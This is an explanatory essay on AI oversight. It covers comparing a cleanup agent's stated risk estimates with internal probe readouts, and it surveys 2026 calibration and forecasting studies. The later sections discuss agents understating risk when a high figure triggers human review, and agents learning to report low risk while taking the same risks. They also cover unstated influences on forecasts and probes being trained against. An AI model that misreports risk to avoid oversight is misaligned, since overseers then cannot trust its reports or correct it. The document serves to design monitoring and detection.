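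Importance sampling could help test that readout by producing more dangerous situations than ordinary runs would. A researcher could generate runs with a changed agent, then feed each transcript to the original agent and record the original's activations, since the change might have altered the signal the probe is meant to read. Weighting each run by p(x)/q(x) would restore the true frequencies, so the researcher could check the probe's calibration on far more disasters than 25,000 ordinary runs would provide.

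## Checking stated risk judgements against internal readouts

The easiest way to learn an agent's risk estimate is to ask for it. An overseer who also has a risk readout can compare the two numbers. If the cleanup agent says its next deletion has a 1% chance of destroying something important, but the readout is 12%, the overseer needs to explain the gap, and it helps to know how the agent produced its 1%.

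### Where a stated confidence comes from

A language model could work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it could assess each answer while writing it and retrieve the assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). Each prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had already given, and then a request to rate its confidence by picking a class such as "almost certain".

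The most important position in this prompt is the line break straight after the answer. A transformer's activations at one token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the model cannot yet know that a question about confidence is coming. The researchers compared this position with the colon where the model is about to state its confidence, and used the token after the line break as a control. They intervened in four main ways:

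- *Steering:* Adding a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the colon, steering worked best later, in layers 30–35.
- *Restoring:* Replacing the answer's activations with averages from other questions pushed the stated confidence down to the lowest class. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone recovered part of it.
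- *Swapping:* Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.
- *Blocking:* With a shorter prompt, preventing the colon from reading the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking the control token did.

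Blocking the line break's access to the answer also changed about 20% of the ratings, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. These results suggest that the model assesses its answer at the line break and later retrieves the assessment at the colon. This is probably not the only route, since blocking the line break had no effect with the original prompt. There, the information may also have travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route in the settings they studied.

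The stored assessment contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on word probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average word probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

The researchers found a similar pattern on other kinds of question, in a smaller Qwen model, and in Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers. Disrupting the line break alone had little effect in Magistral, because the written reasoning also carried the information.

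These findings make it more plausible that a stated confidence reflects something the model had already computed. They also mean that a probe at the line break may draw on the same information as the statement, so the two could share mistakes. However, the experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas the chance that a deletion harms someone is a fact about the world. An agent that never considered that chance before someone asked would have no stored assessment to retrieve.

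An agent's statement and an internal readout can depend on different parts of the same activations. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence lie at right angles in the residual stream. Readouts along two such directions can still be correlated, because activations may tend to vary along both at once. But researchers can't assume that a probe trained to predict what the agent will say will also predict whether the agent is right.

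### How stated and decoded confidence compare

Most comparisons report the *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which zero is the best possible score. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

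Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before and after answering questions on facts, logic and maths. Answering improved these estimates most in maths, where the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for five open models.

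Kale also trained linear probes on the open models. After the models had answered, the best probes' ECE was lower than that of the stated confidence by 0.17 on facts, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on maths. Their AUROCs were higher by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07.

An overseer would usually want a good forecast before the agent acts, so Kale trained a second predictor on the activations from before the answer. It was trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the probability that the first probe gave after the answer, rather than on labels of right and wrong answers. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration without requiring the model to write an answer.

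Forecasting news events is closer to judging risk, because the outcome depends on what happens in the world. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out to be right. They studied a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers had trained for forecasting, and two general models:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
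|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the forecasting model, the probe ranked forecasts no better than the stated confidence did. The probe was better calibrated, but an overseer could get much of that improvement without it. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could replace 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on such a record, while the model's stated confidences were uncorrected.

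Correcting the numbers in this way can't improve a poor ranking, so the results for the two GLM models are better evidence that activations contain extra information. The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage in AUROC fell to 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111) after the researchers excluded runs whose reasoning gave away the answer.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared several measures of confidence in Qwen3.5-9B before and after correcting each with *Platt scaling*, which turns a score s into σ(as + b), with a and b fitted to known outcomes.

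| Measure | ECE, raw | ECE, corrected | Brier, raw | Brier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence", another output-based score | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

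Before correction, both probes had better Brier scores than every other measure. After correction, the linear probe scored 0.184, barely better than the best output-based measure (0.187) and somewhat better than stated confidence (0.198), but its ECE was then the worst of all six measures.

Sampling can also outperform a probe. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures on the same 842 questions. The Brier score was 0.171 for stated confidence, 0.152 for a probe and 0.147 for agreement among ten sampled answers, which took about ten times as much compute. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three, mainly because it stayed close to the models' overall success rate of 28%. A forecast of 28% for every question would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.202, but it would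 not help decide which answers to check.

### Making the comparison

Since either number can be badly calibrated, subtracting one from the other reveals little. A better procedure has four steps:

1. *Elicit the statement.* Pause the agent just before it acts, make a copy of it, and ask the copy for the probability of a specific event, such as "this deletion destroys a file that someone needs and cannot recover".
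2. *Take the readout.* Apply the probe to the original agent at the same point, so that the question cannot affect the activations. The probe's training labels must describe the same event.
3. *Calibrate both.* Use outcomes that played no part in training the probe to find how often harm follows each stated probability and each level of the readout.
4. *Compare the calibrated numbers.* Check whether they still differ, and whether the readout helps to predict harm among runs in which the agent said the same thing.

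The third step needs data from the kind of task the agent is doing. Shi and colleagues corrected the output-based scores of three commercial models using data pooled from several tasks. The overall ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within individual tasks it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. An agent that understates risk for deletions and overstates it for emails could look well calibrated overall.

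Suppose the overseer has records of 100 runs in which the cleanup agent said 1%, and six of them ended in harm. The agent's 1% then means about 6%. The table shows the average penalty for giving the same forecast in all 100 runs:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the agent said | 0.059 | 0.286 |
| 6%, the observed rate | 0.056 | 0.227 |
| 12%, the readout in the current run | 0.060 | 0.247 |

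The agent's forecast is about 4% worse than the best one on the Brier score but 26% worse on the log score, so the understatement is much easier to see on the log score. The two scores also rank the errors differently. A forecast of 1% does slightly better than 12% on the Brier score but clearly worse on the log score. An overseer who cares about missed dangers should prefer the log score here, or at least report both.

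Six harmful runs in a hundred are enough to reject the agent's figure of 1%, because a true risk of 1% would produce six or more only about once in 2,000 such tests. The evidence against 12% is weaker, since that risk would produce six or fewer about 4% of the time. Checking a stated risk of one in a million would run into the limits on measuring rare events.

Calibrating the statement has already removed much of the disagreement. In terms of odds, 12% is about 13 times as high as 1% but only about twice as high as 6%. The remaining difference could be real information about risk, but the overseer needs more runs with the same statement to find out. Suppose the agent said 1% in 1,000 runs and 60 ended in harm. The readout was above 10% in 300 of these runs, and 36 of those ended in harm, which is 12%. Of the other 700, 24 ended in harm, which is 3.4%. The readout then separates more dangerous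 deletions from safer ones that the agent gave the same stated risk. Using 12% and 3.4% instead of 6% for every run would improve the log score from 0.227 to 0.215, where lower is better.

If harm had instead followed 6% of the time in both groups, the readout would add no information beyond the statement, and the overseer could ignore the 12%.

When statements vary, a regression can serve the same purpose. Let S be the log-odds of the stated risk and R the log-odds of the readout. The overseer fits σ(a + bS + cR) to some of the outcomes and tests it on the rest. If including R does not improve the forecasts, the readout adds nothing that this method can detect.

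### When the numbers agree and when they don't

If the agent's stated risk estimate and the internal readout are both low after calibration, the overseer has some reason to let the agent go ahead. But both can be too low for the same reason. For example, if the agent doesn't know that a backup is empty, neither its words nor its activations will reflect that danger.

Stated judgements and internal readouts can also agree only because both reflect how hard a task is overall. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and probe readouts. Calibrating both separately for each combination of model and task raised it to 0.83, mostly because some combinations were harder than others. Stated and internal risk estimates could similarly both be low for deletions on average but differ on which deletions are dangerous.

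If the agent's stated risk estimate and the internal readout are both high, the overseer should usually stop the agent and look for a safer option. If the agent goes ahead anyway, the problem may be its attitude to risk or the instructions it received.

When an agent states a low risk but the readout is high, the agent may be understating the risk. This gap is a good reason to examine the action, but it is weak evidence of deception, because ordinary errors can also produce it. When the agent states a high risk but the readout is low, the agent may have learned to sound cautious, or it may have noticed something that the probe's training did not cover, such as a folder name that matches a live database. The overseer can ask the agent for its reason and check it, which is much less trouble than losing a database.

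Fixed cutoffs make these patterns unreliable. When Ghosh and colleagues divided confidence into high and low at 50%, they found 86 cases where the model stated low confidence but its sampled answers mostly agreed, and only 9 of the reverse. This imbalance doesn't establish that models greatly understate their confidence, because in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the calibrated stated confidence never exceeded 50% and so could never count as high. Without a cutoff, the average difference between stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers was close to zero.

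People who review a disagreement should record their own judgement before they see either number. Shi and colleagues had groups of three people answer questions about safety-related tasks. On questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, the groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from the model. Shi and colleagues did not establish that people were assigned to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

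### Telling ordinary errors from concealment

Several explanations could account for a stated risk of 1% and a readout of 12%. Each one predicts something that the overseer can test:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Poor wording: the agent rated the chance that its script would crash | The statement rises when the question names the harm, while the readout stays the same |
| Rounding: the agent uses only a few familiar numbers | It gives finer answers when asked for odds, such as "one in how many?" |
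| Probe error | The readout is wrong about known outcomes in similar cases |
| Later reasoning | The readout falls at the step where the agent finds a backup |
| Concealment | The statement falls when a high number would have consequences for the agent, while its other behaviour still reflects a higher risk |

Poor wording deserves attention first because its effects can be very large. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models to express their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The numbers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choices. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases.

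The researchers offered 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, and the model passed in 27% of those confident cases. A model that believed it had a 90% chance of being right should have answered, for an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models' stated confidence conflicted with their choices in these cases even though nobody had given them a reason to deceive.

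A stated risk estimate may also reflect a decision the agent has already made. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an earlier finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer far better than it predicts whether the answer will be right. Similarly, an agent might report that deleting a file is low-risk because it has already decided to delete it. Asking about the risk before the agent chooses an action would help test this.

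Whether later reasoning is a likely explanation depends on the task. Sarfati and colleagues prevented a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecasting model from reasoning before it answered. Its stated confidence hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between answers with and without reasoning, and it gave its usual answer 67% of the time. Reasoning would rarely explain a large gap in a model like that. Reasoning is a better explanation for mathematical work, where answering the question made the commercial models in Kale's study much better at judging their success.

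To test for concealment, the overseer could vary the consequences of stating a high risk. In half of the runs, the overseer would tell the agent in the prompt that any stated risk above 5% triggers a human review. Suppose the agent's average stated risk is 7% without this rule and 2% with it, while the readout stays at 12% and harm is equally common in both halves. Poor wording, rounding and probe error should affect both halves alike, so they cannot explain the drop from 7% to 2%.

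The agent's precautions provide another check. Suppose making a backup reduces the agent's reward by 5 points but prevents a loss of 100. An agent that maximises its average reward should make the backup if it thinks the risk of that loss is above 5%. If it says the risk is 2% and makes the backup anyway, its choice doesn't match its stated estimate. A very cautious agent might make the backup even at 2%, so the overseer should first see what it does when the risks are known.

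A result like this would show that the agent's stated risk estimate depends on the consequences of giving it, but not that the agent intends to deceive anyone, because training could have produced a habit of giving low estimates under review. The distinction between intent and habit hardly matters for deciding whether to trust the statement.

An agent can also report a reasonable number without saying what it is based on. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. The probe's readout moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

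The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which seems an overstatement. The stated probability itself had moved, so an overseer could have discovered each article's influence by comparing the two forecasts, without examining activations. The omissions also may not have been deliberate. When the researchers inserted a misleading article instead, the model adopted its claims and cited it in 81% of questions, and adopted them without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

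### Is the readout worth having?

Simpler methods often do as well as internal readouts, which weakens the case for relying on readouts. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, output-based measures came close to the linear probe after calibration, and in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, agreement among samples beat the probe. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words of each question. At the first layer where the probe became informative, it failed to beat this classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall.

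These studies mostly measure average accuracy when models have no obvious reason to misreport their confidence. An overseer might value a readout most when the agent does have such a reason. The agent chooses its words, and training can shape them directly. It has less direct control over a probe's output, particularly if it hasn't been trained against that probe. A probe can therefore be worth keeping even if it is no more accurate on average than the agent's stated judgements, as long as it fails in different cases.

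Repeated mistakes offer some evidence for this. On SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious, Qwen gave the same answer in all five samples for 62% of items. Agreement among samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.560, while a confidence estimator that Shi and colleagues trained on the model's questions, reasoning and answers reached 0.665. The researchers added trainable weights to the network, so the estimator did not simply read the original model's activations. Still, the result shows how a trained signal could catch errors the model repeats in every sample.

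A probe can also monitor every step of a long task without interrupting the agent to ask a question, and it costs far less than sampling ten answers. An overseer could run it continuously and reserve questions and repeated sampling for steps where the readout is high. This helps only if the readout predicts harm among runs in which the agent states the same risk.

### What training does to the two numbers

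Developers can train a model to state better probabilities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* studies a reasoning model that states overconfident probabilities, though a probe at the end of its reasoning is much better calibrated. The researchers trained the model to state the probe's estimates. They also tried training it on the share of its sampled answers that were right. This share estimated the model's accuracy even better than the probe did, but training on it produced a less calibrated model.

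*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gets a similar effect without retraining, by steering the model's stated confidence to match its internal signal for accuracy. Nikas and colleagues found that their fine-tuning along ambiguity directions improved calibration mainly by reducing overconfidence, with little effect on accuracy.

A probe adds less when the model's stated confidence is more accurate. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on difficult maths questions. For an ordinary Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative. After the model was trained to state its confidence accurately, the probe's AUROC was 0.929 and the best alternative's was 0.865. The model's stated confidence then also had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the probe.

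Training an agent to repeat its readout also removes an independent check. If an error in the probe makes the readout 12%, the agent may learn to say 12% too, and the two numbers will agree because of the error. An overseer could instead train the agent's stated estimates on outcomes or one set of probes, and keep another probe out of training to check them.

An agent that loses reward whenever it reports a high risk might learn to report lower numbers while taking the same risks.

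Training an agent directly on a readout can likewise make the readout stop tracking the agent's estimate. After any substantial training, the overseer should recalibrate both the stated judgement and the readout, because the same statement or activations may no longer mean the same thing.

### Laboratory practice

Laboratories already use some of the necessary tools. Google, for example, runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but not to check the model's own claims about risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring, deliberate underperformance in tests, and an alignment assessment that includes cheating and overreach. A comparison of stated risks with internal readouts would fit well in an assessment like that.

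It is unclear whether any laboratory used readouts for this purpose in its 2026 system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. A useful account would name the harmful event, give the number of times it occurred at each level of stated risk, and report whether the readout predicted harm among actions the model had rated equally safe. It would also need to disclose whether the model had been trained on either the stated risk or the readout.
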